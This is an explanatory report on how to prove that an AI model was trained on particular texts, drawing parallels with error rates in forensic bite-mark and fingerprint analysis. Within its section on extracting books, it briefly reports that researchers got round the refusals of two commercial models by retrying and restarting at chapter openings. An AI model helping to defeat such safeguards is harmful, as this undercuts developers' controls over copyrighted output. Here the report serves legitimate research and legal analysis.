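In March 2026 the Oregon Legislature addressed the problem of old precedents by passing a law that names bite-mark analysis, along with two others, as a discredited discipline and gives people a new way to challenge convictions that relied on it. They must show a reasonable probability that the trial would have ended differently without the evidence. The law does not allow challenges to evidence from "objective and validated computational methods" that have replaced the old visual comparisons. A maker of AI detection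 software would presumably want its product to qualify for this exemption, but it would have to show that its method had been validated.

Robert Lyons was the first person to benefit. A court vacated his murder conviction on 16 June, and he left jail a month later after 37 years in custody, although he still faces the original charges. Wilson (2026) reports in *A 1989 Eugene murder conviction relied on junk science* that the dentist in his case had no forensic training and became involved because one of the detectives was his patient. He too pressed models of the suspect's teeth onto the body. The dentist applied the method very badly, but even a careful one would have had no sound basis for declaring a match.

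### The missing error rate in membership inference

Unlike bite-mark comparison, membership inference tests can easily be repeatable and reproducible, because two auditors who run the same program on the same text and weights should get the same score. Their accuracy is much harder to establish.

In the simplest test, the auditor computes the model's loss on an article and reports the article as a member of the training data if the loss falls below a chosen threshold. Training lowers the loss on the text it uses, so a member should be unusually predictable. But the loss is also low on text that anyone could predict, such as a weather report or a standard legal notice. A low loss therefore means little until the auditor knows how often the model would predict the article equally well without having learned from it. Likewise, a bruise that resembles a row of teeth means little until someone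 knows how many other people's teeth would fit. Newer tests adjust for each text's difficulty, but the auditor still needs to know their false positive rate.

Zhang and colleagues argue that no test of this kind can prove a training-data claim about a commercial model. Their first premise is that a positive result is convincing only if the auditor can show the test has a low false positive rate. This is essentially PCAST's demand for measured accuracy, and it is hard to dispute.

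The next premise concerns what that rate has to measure. The auditor is accusing one developer of training one model on one article. The relevant question is how often the test would flag this article in models built exactly as this one was, but without the article. In symbols:

FPR = Pr[ T(f, x) ∈ S ], where f is a model trained without x

Here x is the article, f is the model, T(f, x) is the test score and S is the range of scores the auditor treats as positive. The probability arises because training is partly random, for example in the starting weights, so each run would produce a slightly different model.

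The last premise is that, in practice, the auditor has no model that differs from the deployed one only in lacking the article. Measuring the false positive rate would require training the model again without the article, preferably many times. An outsider does not know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and repeating even one training run of a large commercial model would be prohibitively expensive. If all three premises hold, the auditor cannot know the false positive rate, and the test cannot prove the claim.

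This would undermine the publisher's best statistical argument, that 190 flagged articles out of 2,000 are too many to be due to chance. The argument assumed a false positive rate of 5 per cent, which the auditor would have no sound way to obtain. Zhang and colleagues accept evidence from random strings planted in advance and from long verbatim output, because neither depends on retraining the model.

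### Three substitutes for the missing model

Auditors usually try to avoid the problem by keeping the model fixed and changing the documents. They run the test on articles the developer cannot have used, count how many it flags, and report the result as the false positive rate.

Zhang and colleagues give a simple example of how this can go wrong. Suppose that a model trained without the disputed article still has a 50 per cent chance of predicting its text very well, through some accident of training, and that this never happens with other articles. An auditor who tests a thousand other articles will get no false positives and report a false positive rate of zero, but the true chance of a false accusation about the disputed article is 50 per cent. The example is artificial, but an auditor with only one model to examine cannot rule out such an accident.

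Choosing comparison documents causes more trouble in practice. The easiest choice is articles published after the model's training data ended, since the developer cannot have used them. But newer articles mention newer people and events, and the model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. A test could then separate old articles from new ones perfectly without showing whether the model was trained on the old ones.

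Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that this was a serious problem in published research. For each of eight collections of supposed members and non-members that researchers had used to evaluate membership inference, they wrote a simple program that tried to sort the documents without consulting any model. One program looked for dates in the text, while others learned which words were more common in each group.

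On every collection, these programs beat the best published test that did have access to a model. If the two groups had differed only in membership, all the programs should have done no better than guessing. The table shows the share of members each method found in five of the collections.

| Collection | False positive rate | Best published test | Program that ignored the model |
|---|---|---|---|
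| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages about events) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg (books) | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

WikiMIA's members came from before 2017 and its non-members from 2023 onwards, so checking whether a page mentioned a date after 2022 was enough to beat the best published test. On three of the eight collections, though, the margin was under one percentage point. Das, Zhang and Tramèr also wrote the argument against membership inference with one other colleague, so the two papers are not independent. But the blind programs are simple, and a sceptic could easily rebuild them.

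The results mean that the published scores are not evidence that membership inference tests work, because the scores could reflect the dates and wording of the documents. The results do not prove that the tests fail. The bite-mark studies that always included the true biter had a similar defect, since an examiner could do well without the skill the study was meant to measure. Das and colleagues recommend testing on models whose developers randomly set aside part of the data before training. Zhang and colleagues report that current tests are largely ineffective once researchers remove the differences between the groups.

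The study of O'Reilly books also compared older texts with newer ones, but this criticism applies less to it because the model had to choose between versions of the same paragraph in each question. And if the age of the books explained the whole result, GPT-4o Mini, which has the same cut-off date, should probably have scored well too.

A second substitute is to compare articles from just before the cut-off date with articles from just after it, as researchers have done with scientific papers from February and March 2023. These groups are much more alike, but they differ even one month apart. Das and colleagues found that papers from March were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a phrase associated with one conference's deadline.

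This approach also covers very little of the publisher's archive. Only a few dozen of the 2,000 articles may date from the right month, and the developer may not have used those. A developer whose training data ended in April 2023 might have copied the newspaper's site in 2022 and never gone back. The April articles would then all be non-members, and the test would find nothing even though the developer had used hundreds of older articles. If the announced cut-off date is wrong, some of the supposed non-members are members.

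The remaining substitute is unpublished drafts. The publisher keeps earlier drafts of its articles, which no developer can have collected from the web, and the auditor checks whether the model predicts the published versions better. Each draft has the same date, subject and author as the published article. The article may still be more predictable because an editor has polished it. The more serious problem is that publishing an article also changes what appears elsewhere on the web.

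Zhang and colleagues make this point with another version of their Harry Potter example. They imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random from a list, so that the first book could equally well have been *Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone*. They note that both names are equally common in Britain. A model trained without the novels would still rate the Harry Potter version as more likely, because the web is full of references to him. The random choice of name therefore doesn't make the comparison fair. That would require replacing Harry with Leo everywhere on the web, adjusting all the popular culture that the books inspired, and training the model again.

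This objection is very strong for famous books and much weaker for obscure or private text. Other outlets will repeat a major scoop, but they are unlikely to quote a paywalled report on a parish council, and a clinic's letters should appear almost nowhere else.

### Close relatives of the disputed document

A private document may still closely resemble other private documents. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, illustrated this problem with an imagined trial. An auditor gives a judge a list of records that a company allegedly trained on, with evidence that the test used to identify them has a low false positive rate. The judge passes the list to the company, which finds or creates new records that closely resemble the listed ones but cannot have been in the training data. The company asks the judge to run the auditor's test on these new records.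 The test flags many of them too, and the judge dismisses the case.

In their experiments on image classifiers, the false positive rate for such lookalikes was up to several thousand times the rate for the whole dataset. Rezaei and Liu concluded that the tests could identify a group of similar records that the model had memorised, but could not reliably identify which of them the company had used. They thought the tests were suitable for guiding an investigation, but not as proof in the way courts use DNA matches.

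The imaginary company has an advantage because it can search for the records most likely to fool the test. A fairer comparison would use the kinds of lookalikes the developer might really have had. For the publisher, these are rival newspapers' reports of the same events, and for the clinic, letters from other clinics that use the same templates.

The problem persists in newer models. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) finds that standard audits still confuse the use of a specific record with exposure to similar content, and concludes that a positive score from the model alone is not valid proof of an individual copyright or licensing claim. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), Ertan, Böge and colleagues consider these tests insufficient on their own, partly because a developer may be able to weaken the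 signals they depend on.

### Open recipes and pooled evidence

One reply to Zhang and colleagues is that the missing model can sometimes be built. Some developers publish their training data and recipe, so researchers can train a reference model without the disputed documents. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), for example, re-runs official training steps of the open model OLMo 2 and detects an effect of training that the usual tests largely miss. This weakens the premise that nobody can observe how a model would behave without the data.

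Zhang and colleagues answer that a low false positive rate on an open model holds only for that model, its data and the documents tested. PCAST similarly requires an expert to show that the validation samples are relevant to the case. An auditor could argue that the commercial model works in a similar way, but it may differ in its size, its data and the number of times it processed each document.

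A regulator could do better by requiring the developer either to hand over its data and training code or to train the reference model. But anyone who has the complete training data can search it for the publisher's articles, so an exact reference model is easiest to get in the cases where it is least needed. Open models are still useful for finding out whether a type of test has any foundational validity before anyone uses it to accuse a company.

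Pooling is a more promising reply, because an auditor who uses dataset inference makes a claim only about the collection. An accident of training might make it look as if a model had used one article when it hadn't, but similar accidents are unlikely to affect most of an archive. Pooling therefore weakens the premise that the auditor must know how this exact model would have treated each article. It also helps when the signal from a single document is too faint to detect. The OLMo 2 study confirms that claims about single documents and claims about collections need very different amounts of evidence.

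Pooling does not remove a consistent difference between the two groups of documents, and it can make such a difference look like proof. Suppose that the developer used none of the publisher's articles, but that the model finds them slightly easier to predict than the newer articles in the comparison group. The average gap is a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual articles vary. With 20 articles in each group, nobody would notice it. With 2,000 in each, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand attempts, and the auditor would report strong evidence of something that never happened. (These figures are also invented.)

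The statistics would also be misleading if the auditor treated the articles as independent when many repeat the same news agency copy. Rawson and his colleagues made a similar mistake when they multiplied probabilities for neighbouring teeth.

A pooled test is most convincing when chance decided which documents the developer could have obtained. Imagine that a clinic sent the letters of half its patients, chosen at random, to a transcription company that later sold them to a developer. The clinic never shared the other half. Both sets would have the same dates, doctors and templates, and neither would have spread across the web, since nobody published them. If the model then predicted the first set consistently better, the developer would struggle to find an innocent explanation. Few accusers will have such a comparison group, because most publishers put everything online and start looking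 for one only after they suspect a developer.

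## Planted markers and verbatim output: evidence with a calculable error rate

A publisher can create its own comparison group in advance by generating random strings, publishing one and keeping the rest secret. Researchers call the published string a canary.

Suppose the newspaper publisher makes a list of 1,000 strings of random letters and digits, picks one by lottery and hides it in the code of a new article's web page. Readers won't see it, but a program that collects web pages will copy it along with the article. Two years later, an auditor computes a new model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the developer never used the page, the published string is equally likely to hold any rank. If it comes first, either the model learned from the page or the result is a one-in-a-thousand coincidence.

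### Why the error rate is at most k/N

Zhang and colleagues give a short proof that this works. Let N be the number of strings on the list, and suppose the auditor decides in advance to report a positive result if the published string ranks in the top k. Take any model that was trained without that string. It ranks the N strings in some order, and at most k of them can be in the top k. The lottery gave every string the same 1/N chance of publication, so the chance that it chose one of those k is at most k/N:

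FPR = Pr[ rank(f, x) ≤ k ] ≤ k/N, where f is a model trained without x

With 1,000 candidates, the false positive rate is at most 0.1 per cent if the auditor requires the planted string to rank first, and at most 1 per cent if the auditor accepts any rank in the top ten. These bounds hold for any model the developer could have trained without the string, so nobody has to retrain a model. Tests designed after publication have no such bound because the text was not chosen at random.

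The random draw also protects against false positives from a model that predicts a disputed text well without having been trained on it. A model may predict one of the 1,000 strings unusually well, but the publisher is unlikely to have drawn that one.

Several canaries are much stronger evidence than one. In a hypothetical case where the publisher holds a separate lottery for each of 50 articles, about five of the published strings should land in the top 100 of their lists by chance. The probability of 20 or more doing so by chance is less than one in ten million. This calculation is sound because the lotteries are independent, unlike articles that repeat the same news agency copy.

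The bound applies only to the test the auditor planned. If an auditor tries 20 models and reports only the one that ranked the string first, the chance of a false accusation could be up to 2 per cent, rather than 0.1 per cent.

The proof depends on two conditions. First, the string must be drawn at random, and the publisher must be able to show that it was. If an editor makes up the string, it may contain a familiar pattern that any model could easily predict. Second, the choice of string must not influence anything else the model might learn from. Harry Potter's name would fail this condition even if J.K. Rowling had drawn it by lottery, because so many people have written about him. A meaningless string that readers cannot see meets the condition because nobody will write about it.

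A site that copies the whole page may copy the canary too, so a positive result shows only that the developer used the page or a copy of it. The publisher could narrow down the source by planting different strings in the subscriber version and the version it licenses to libraries.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article. That would give a billion candidates, too many to test, but the auditor could compare the published number with a random sample of the others. Whether the auditor tests every candidate or only a sample, the test requires the model's token probabilities, which the developer may not provide. A developer could also remove hidden text before training.

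### Watermarks

A data watermark applies the same idea to the wording of a whole text. The publisher generates a random secret key that divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. Software then writes or rewords the text with a slight preference for green words. Readers should notice nothing, but a model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference, and an auditor can test for it by counting green words in the model's output. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage contains 28 green tokens, when about 9 would be expected by chance. The probability of that happening by accident is about 7 in 100 trillion.

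The key serves the same purpose as a canary, because a model that has never seen the watermarked text should not systematically favor this key's green words over those of any other key the publisher might have drawn.

A newspaper would find watermarks difficult to use. It would have to let software reword its journalism, which reporters would probably resist, and it may have too little text. Zhang and colleagues report that a test can detect a watermark with high confidence when as little as 5 per cent of the training text carries it. But 2,000 articles would make up only about 0.006 per cent of even the small dataset in Liu and colleagues' experiment, roughly 800 times less.

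### Why long passages rarely appear by chance

If a text has no planted marker, an auditor can try to get the model to reproduce the text. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is a New York Times article that ChatGPT had memorised, about a Russian military unit said to have offered bounties for killing coalition forces in Afghanistan. A reporter could have finished the article's opening sentence in many ways. If a model finishes it exactly as the newspaper did and continues to match for several more sentences, it almost certainly learned those words from somewhere.

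Zhang and colleagues treat verbatim output as another ranking test, in which the real text ranks first among all the plausible continuations. If there are U continuations, all about equally likely beforehand, and the auditor tries P prompts, the false positive rate is roughly P/U at most. But nobody can count the plausible continuations of a news story, and they are not equally likely. P/U therefore supports an argument that the rate is tiny, but unlike k/N, it does not give the auditor a figure to report.

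*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a model that assigned a 90 per cent probability to every correct token would produce a given 50-token passage only about 0.5 per cent of the time, and a given 100-token passage about 0.003 per cent of the time. Models rarely assign probabilities that high to text they have not memorised.

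By the same reasoning, an auditor has to rule out other explanations for a verbatim match. If the prompt contains the passage, the model can simply copy it. With web search on, the model may be copying the article from the search results rather than reproducing it from training data. Some passages have just one likely continuation, such as a copyright notice, a famous quotation or a list of consecutive numbers. The model may also have learned the passage from another site that quoted it. The auditor should report how many prompts failed as well, because every attempt increases P.

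### Extracting books from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They tried to extract thirteen books and, as a control, a novel published on 31 July 2025, long after the models' training data ended. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then only asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers had to get round the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

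They counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* had the right characters and a similar scene, but it scored zero because the wording was different. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the American edition of the first book.

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
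|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These results are not typical, because the researchers mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised and generally reported the run that extracted the most. Most of their attempts on books still in copyright recovered 10 per cent or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of four books, including two in copyright in the United States, the Harry Potter novel and *1984*.

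GPT-4.1 continued the Harry Potter novel only after 5,179 attempts. That much effort may matter in deciding who is responsible for the copying, and Cooper and colleagues think the case against a developer is stronger when simple prompts are enough. The number of attempts makes little difference to the claim that the model was trained on the book, because there are vastly more than a few thousand ways to write 821 words and the prompts supplied only the book's opening.

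Ahmed and colleagues claim only that the models learned from the passages they extracted, except where they recovered a whole book. By that reasoning, if a chatbot recites ten of the publisher's articles, the auditor has evidence about those ten, not about 2,000.

The control novel yielded no extracted text, as expected, but one book is weak evidence for an error rate. Cooper and colleagues ran more thorough controls on models whose weights anyone can download. They tested 14 of these models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers are known to have used. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, each time giving the model 50 tokens of text and calculating the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a probability of at least one in 1,000 as successful extraction.

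In one control, the researchers tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could reproduce text in only four small areas, all well-known quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. They also tested Meta's Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. For one of these, a novel, they reported about 62,000 overlapping passages. The model had less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of producing any of these passages, except for the copyright notice and popular quotations.

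This is good evidence of foundational validity, because the researchers knew the right answers in advance. But the evidence comes from books, so an auditor applying the method to news stories should run similar controls on recent articles from the same newspaper.

### When a model completes text that was deleted from its data

The hardest case for this kind of evidence is an experiment in which Liu and colleagues deleted passages from the training data and retrained the model. The retrained model still completed about 40 per cent of the deleted passages. An auditor would have wrongly reported all of those completed passages as members of the training data, at least if membership requires an exact copy.

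But 40 per cent is not the false positive rate for a newspaper article. Liu and colleagues started with passages that their first model had already memorised, and models tend to memorise text that appears many times in slightly different versions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set up the same experiment on the open model OLMo-2-1B, and many of the memorised passages it found were software licences and other boilerplate. The test also required the model to produce only 25 tokens, or about 19 words, while Ahmed and colleagues required at least 100 words.

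Liu and colleagues also looked for completions that did more than continue an obvious pattern or reconstruct similar text in the data. They found none in models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

Their second experiment is more worrying because a dishonest developer could imitate it. They chose three recent texts of about 1,000 characters each, including part of a New York Times article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 garbled copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, so hardly any run of consecutive words survived. They then gave existing models a little extra training on the garbled copies. Even the smallest model, with half a billion weights, could then complete a target text word for word.

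A developer that did this could search its training data for the article, find no match and truthfully report that it was not there. The auditor's test would still be right in the sense that matters to the publisher, because the developer needed the article to make the garbled copies. A regulator that asks a developer whether its data contained an article should therefore also ask about altered copies.

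If the developer is honest, the more likely explanation is that the text came from a near-duplicate on another site. The auditor can make this less plausible by choosing passages that nobody else seems to have quoted, even in part. The developer can respond by producing the near-duplicate from its data, which would also show the regulator where the words came from.

### GEMA v OpenAI

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court accepted verbatim output as proof in a lawsuit against OpenAI. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and composers, had sued over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Bochum" and "Männer". The law professor Förster (2026) quotes examples in which the prompts told the chatbot that it was an expert on lyrics and asked for the words of a named song. The chatbot gave them exactly or almost exactly.

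The prompts contained none of the lyrics, so the model was not repeating them from the prompt. The court ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex, according to PwC's *LG München*. According to an editorial headnote to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt can convince a court that a model has memorised the work. German civil judges must be convinced that a fact is true, which is a higher standard than more likely than not.

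GEMA's case was easier than the newspaper publisher's would be. PwC's summary takes the lyrics' presence in the training data as given, so the judges only had to decide whether the models had retained them. Unlike a publisher complaining about its paywall, GEMA also did not have to show which website the lyrics came from, because its rights cover the words wherever they appear.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that GEMA also won its claims for information and damages but lost a claim about altered lyrics that the chatbot had wrongly attributed. OpenAI has appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the decision covers only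 the nine lyrics.

In July 2026, the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must pay damages. The order (LG München I, 2026) also bars Suno from copying, without GEMA's consent, five musical works and the chorus of a sixth to train a music model in the United States.

### When nothing comes out

A developer may have used a text even if an auditor extracts none of it. Cooper and colleagues' results for two novels show this. Both novels were in Books3, which the developers of all three models in the table used for training. The figures show how much of each book lay in 50-token passages that the model had at least a 1 per cent chance of reproducing.

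| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was one of the writers who sued Meta over its use of their books. Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in that case and a similar one against Anthropic found no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the plaintiffs' works. An auditor who treated failed extraction as proof that a book was not used would have wrongly concluded that Meta had not used *Sandman Slim*.

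A model may also have memorised more than an auditor manages to extract. GPT-4.1 refused to continue the Harry Potter novel after the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text by starting again at the beginning of each chapter and retrying after refusals. Longer prompts can also help. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. To use a long prompt, however, the auditor must already have the text and must be careful not to count any of it as the model's output.

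Requiring an exact match misses even more. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its training data. They could extract 1.42 per cent of the passages exactly, and 2.57 per cent if they allowed small differences. Even the looser test missed almost all of the passages.

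Canaries can also miss a developer that used the page, since a model may see the string once and retain nothing. The k/N bound limits only false positives. The publisher also has to plant its canaries before the developer collects the data. It can mark new articles to detect their use in future models, but it cannot mark the copies of its 2,000 articles that a developer may already have.

For those articles, verbatim output is the best remaining evidence from the model itself, but the publisher may not get any. Models are most likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and a developer could have found such text in many places. Verbatim output of a paywalled report on a parish council would be much stronger evidence of the developer's source, but a model is unlikely to reproduce a report that appeared only once in its training data.

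## Error rates: what fingerprint studies measured and what audits should report

A canary test's false positive rate can be calculated from how the string was randomly chosen. For most other tests, someone has to measure the rate by running the test on cases with known answers. Fingerprint examiners worked for about a century before anyone measured their error rate this way on a large scale, and many told courts that their method was never wrong.

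### The claim of a zero error rate

In 1984 the US Department of Justice called fingerprinting "both infallible and feasible" in a publication that PCAST quotes. Examiners commonly testified that the method always gave the right answer if they followed it correctly, which implied that every mistake was the examiner's and the method's error rate was zero. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit put the rate at one error in 11 million cases, and mock jurors in a later study guessed one in 5.5 million.

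The zero rate was true by definition, because no mistake could count against the method, and it did not measure a defendant's risk of being wrongly identified by an examiner. An auditor could defend a membership inference test in the same way, by blaming each false accusation on a badly chosen threshold or a mislabelled file. A regulator needs the error rate of the whole procedure, including the people who carry it out. PCAST advises judges never to let an expert describe an error rate as "zero", "negligible" or "vanishingly small".

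### Two studies of fingerprint examiners

After the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American, its reviewers called for proper testing. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports the resulting black-box study, which the FBI carried out with the non-profit Noblis.

The researchers recruited 169 practising examiners, who had a median of ten years' experience, and gave each about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair combined a latent print, the kind people leave by accident on objects, with a print from a known person. In 520 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. The researchers made the other 224 difficult by searching a database of 58 million people for somebody else's prints that looked similar.

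Five examiners wrongly declared a match, six times in total, and no two made the same error. Examiners missed true matches far more often, wrongly excluding 7.5 per cent of the same-finger pairs. About 85 per cent of examiners made at least one wrong exclusion, although 65 per cent had said they were unaware of having made any since their training.

The Miami-Dade police ran the other study. Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014), in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, asked 109 examiners to compare 80 latent prints with prints from known people. The examiners made 42 false identifications, even though the researchers had not searched a database for lookalikes, which should have made the task easier. Many of the 42 appeared to be clerical errors, but the researchers could not be certain.

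The table gives PCAST's figures for both studies and for a retest in which 75 of the FBI study's examiners repeated some of their comparisons about seven months later. The table covers only comparisons in which the prints came from different fingers and the examiner reached a conclusion.

| Study | False positives | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and Noblis | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
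| FBI and Noblis, retest | 0 of 476 | 0 | 1 in 160 |
| Miami-Dade | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without 35 apparent clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |

PCAST considers it inappropriate to remove errors after seeing the results. A clerical error can send someone to prison just as a misread print can, and an auditor who swaps two spreadsheet columns can accuse the wrong developer.

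### Why PCAST quoted upper bounds

A study with a limited number of trials can only estimate an error rate. The upper bound is the highest true rate reasonably compatible with the results. If the examiners' true rate had been 1 in 306, a study of this size would have found more than six errors about 95% of the time. PCAST recommended telling jurors that the rates "could be as high as" 1 in 306 and 1 in 18, because it thought underestimating the false positive rate was the main danger.

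The numbers are easy to misread when quoted without that wording. According to the blog post *On a "Ridiculous" Estimate of an "Error Rate for Fingerprint Comparisons"* (2016), the law professor Brandon Garrett wrote in the Washington Post that a study had shown "a 1 in 18 error rate for fingerprint comparison". The forensic scientist Christophe Champod called this ridiculous, and the post agrees. It argues that the FBI study was better designed, that the Miami-Dade figure includes the apparent clerical errors, and that an upper bound is not a best estimate. It adds that a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would catch most errors.

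The first three points are good reasons to report the estimate alongside the bound. The last is plausible, but PCAST found no study that measured how much a second examiner helps. Multiplying the two examiners' error rates may understate how often both err, because a misleading print may fool both. If wrong exclusions in the FBI study had been independent, two examiners would both have wrongly excluded about 0.56 per cent of same-finger pairs, but Ulery and colleagues estimated 0.85 per cent from the data. A second auditor who runs the same program on the same text and weights would catch even fewer errors than a second examiner would, because the program would repeat its own errors.

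The bound also accounts only for uncertainty from the limited number of trials. The examiners knew they were taking a test, and PCAST warns that the rate in real cases may be higher.

### A follow-up with a larger database

The FBI's current database is better at finding prints that look alike but come from different people, so examiners might now make more false identifications. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 156 examiners, assigning each 80 pairs from different fingers and 20 from the same finger. According to *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026), the examiners did not know these proportions and gave 11,394 responses to the different-finger pairs.

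Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.2 per cent of those responses, so the researchers found no evidence that the larger database had raised the rate. But one participant made most of the false identifications, so the average overstates the risk for most examiners and badly understates it for that one.

A membership inference test's error rate could similarly vary with the type of document. The test might make nearly all its errors on weather reports and court listings, which are easy to predict, and almost none on opinion columns. An average over the publisher's whole archive would hide this difference. PCAST recommends measuring fingerprint error rates separately for prints of different quality, and an auditor could do the same for different kinds of article.

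### How to count "inconclusive" answers

Fingerprint examiners may say that a comparison is inconclusive, and researchers disagree about how to count those answers in an error rate. The FBI study's published false positive rate was 0.1 per cent, from six errors in 4,083 comparisons. PCAST left out 455 inconclusive answers and got 0.17 per cent. Leaving out inconclusive answers raises the Miami-Dade study's rate from 3.0 to 4.2 per cent.

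An audit could show a much larger difference. Suppose an auditor tests 100 articles that the developer cannot have used. The test flags 2, clears 38 and gives no clear result for 60. The table compares this invented case with figures that Luby and Kadane (2025) give for the FBI study in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Invented audit | False positive rate in the audit | False positive rate in the FBI study |
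|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 2 of 100 | 2% | 0.1% |
| Leave them out | 2 of 40 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Count them as errors | 62 of 100 | 62% | 21% |

PCAST leaves inconclusive results out of the error rate because the evidence against a defendant usually comes from a conclusive examination. It gives the example of a hypothetical method that, in 1,000 tests, produces 990 inconclusive results, ten false positives and no correct results. Reporting a 1 per cent error rate for this method would be misleading, because every conclusive result was wrong.

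Something similar happened in a study of bullet comparisons that Luby and Kadane analysed. One group of examiners never ruled out a gun based on its fine individual marks, perhaps because some laboratories forbid this unless the examiner has the gun. Their false positive rate was 0.4 per cent with inconclusive answers counted as correct and 100 per cent with those answers left out, so neither rate is a good measure of their skill.

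Other researchers argue that an inconclusive answer can itself be an error, since an examiner taking a test can avoid mistakes by declining to answer. Luby and Kadane propose looking at who gives these answers and on which items. They describe two hypothetical studies in which 25 per cent of answers are inconclusive. In the first, two of eight examiners answer "inconclusive" every time and the others never do, so the examiners are the cause. In the second, every examiner finds the same one of four items inconclusive, so the item is the cause. Real studies fall in between, and Luby and Kadane would treat a share of the inconclusive answers as potential errors, depending on how much the examiners vary.

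In an audit, the right denominator depends on the calculation. To estimate how many of the publisher's 2,000 articles the test would flag by accident, the auditor should divide the number of false positives by all the non-members tested, because the test could have flagged any of them. The true positive rate should likewise be divided by all the members tested. That rate would be zero for PCAST's imaginary method, which never finds a true match, so its flaw would be obvious. The regulator can calculate any of these rates if the audit report gives the numbers of flagged, cleared and inconclusive documents. Chatbot refusals and failed queries should count as inconclusive.

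### How many clean trials an auditor needs

An auditor may report that a test produced no false positives at all. What this is worth depends on the number of trials. If the true false positive rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

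After 100 trials on non-members with no false positives, the false positive rate could still be about 3 per cent. The auditor needs 299 such trials to show that the rate is below 1 per cent, and nearly 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. If one trial produces a false positive, the auditor needs 473 trials instead of 299 to show that the rate is below 1 per cent.

The FBI retest had no errors in 476 trials, but the upper bound on its error rate is about twice as high as the bound for six errors in 3,628 trials. The experiment on extracting books from commercial models had only one control novel, which produced no error. If the whole book counts as one trial, the upper bound on the error rate is 95 per cent.

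The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the disputed documents. The auditor must also fix the threshold before testing the non-members, because anyone who has seen the results can choose a threshold that produces no errors.

If a claim is about a collection, each trial has to test a whole collection. To prove that a test gives false positives for fewer than 1 per cent of developers, an auditor would need 299 trials without a false positive, each on a different unused archive rather than on a single article from the same newspaper. Few researchers have run dataset inference on anywhere near that many archives.

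### The OLMo 2 experiment

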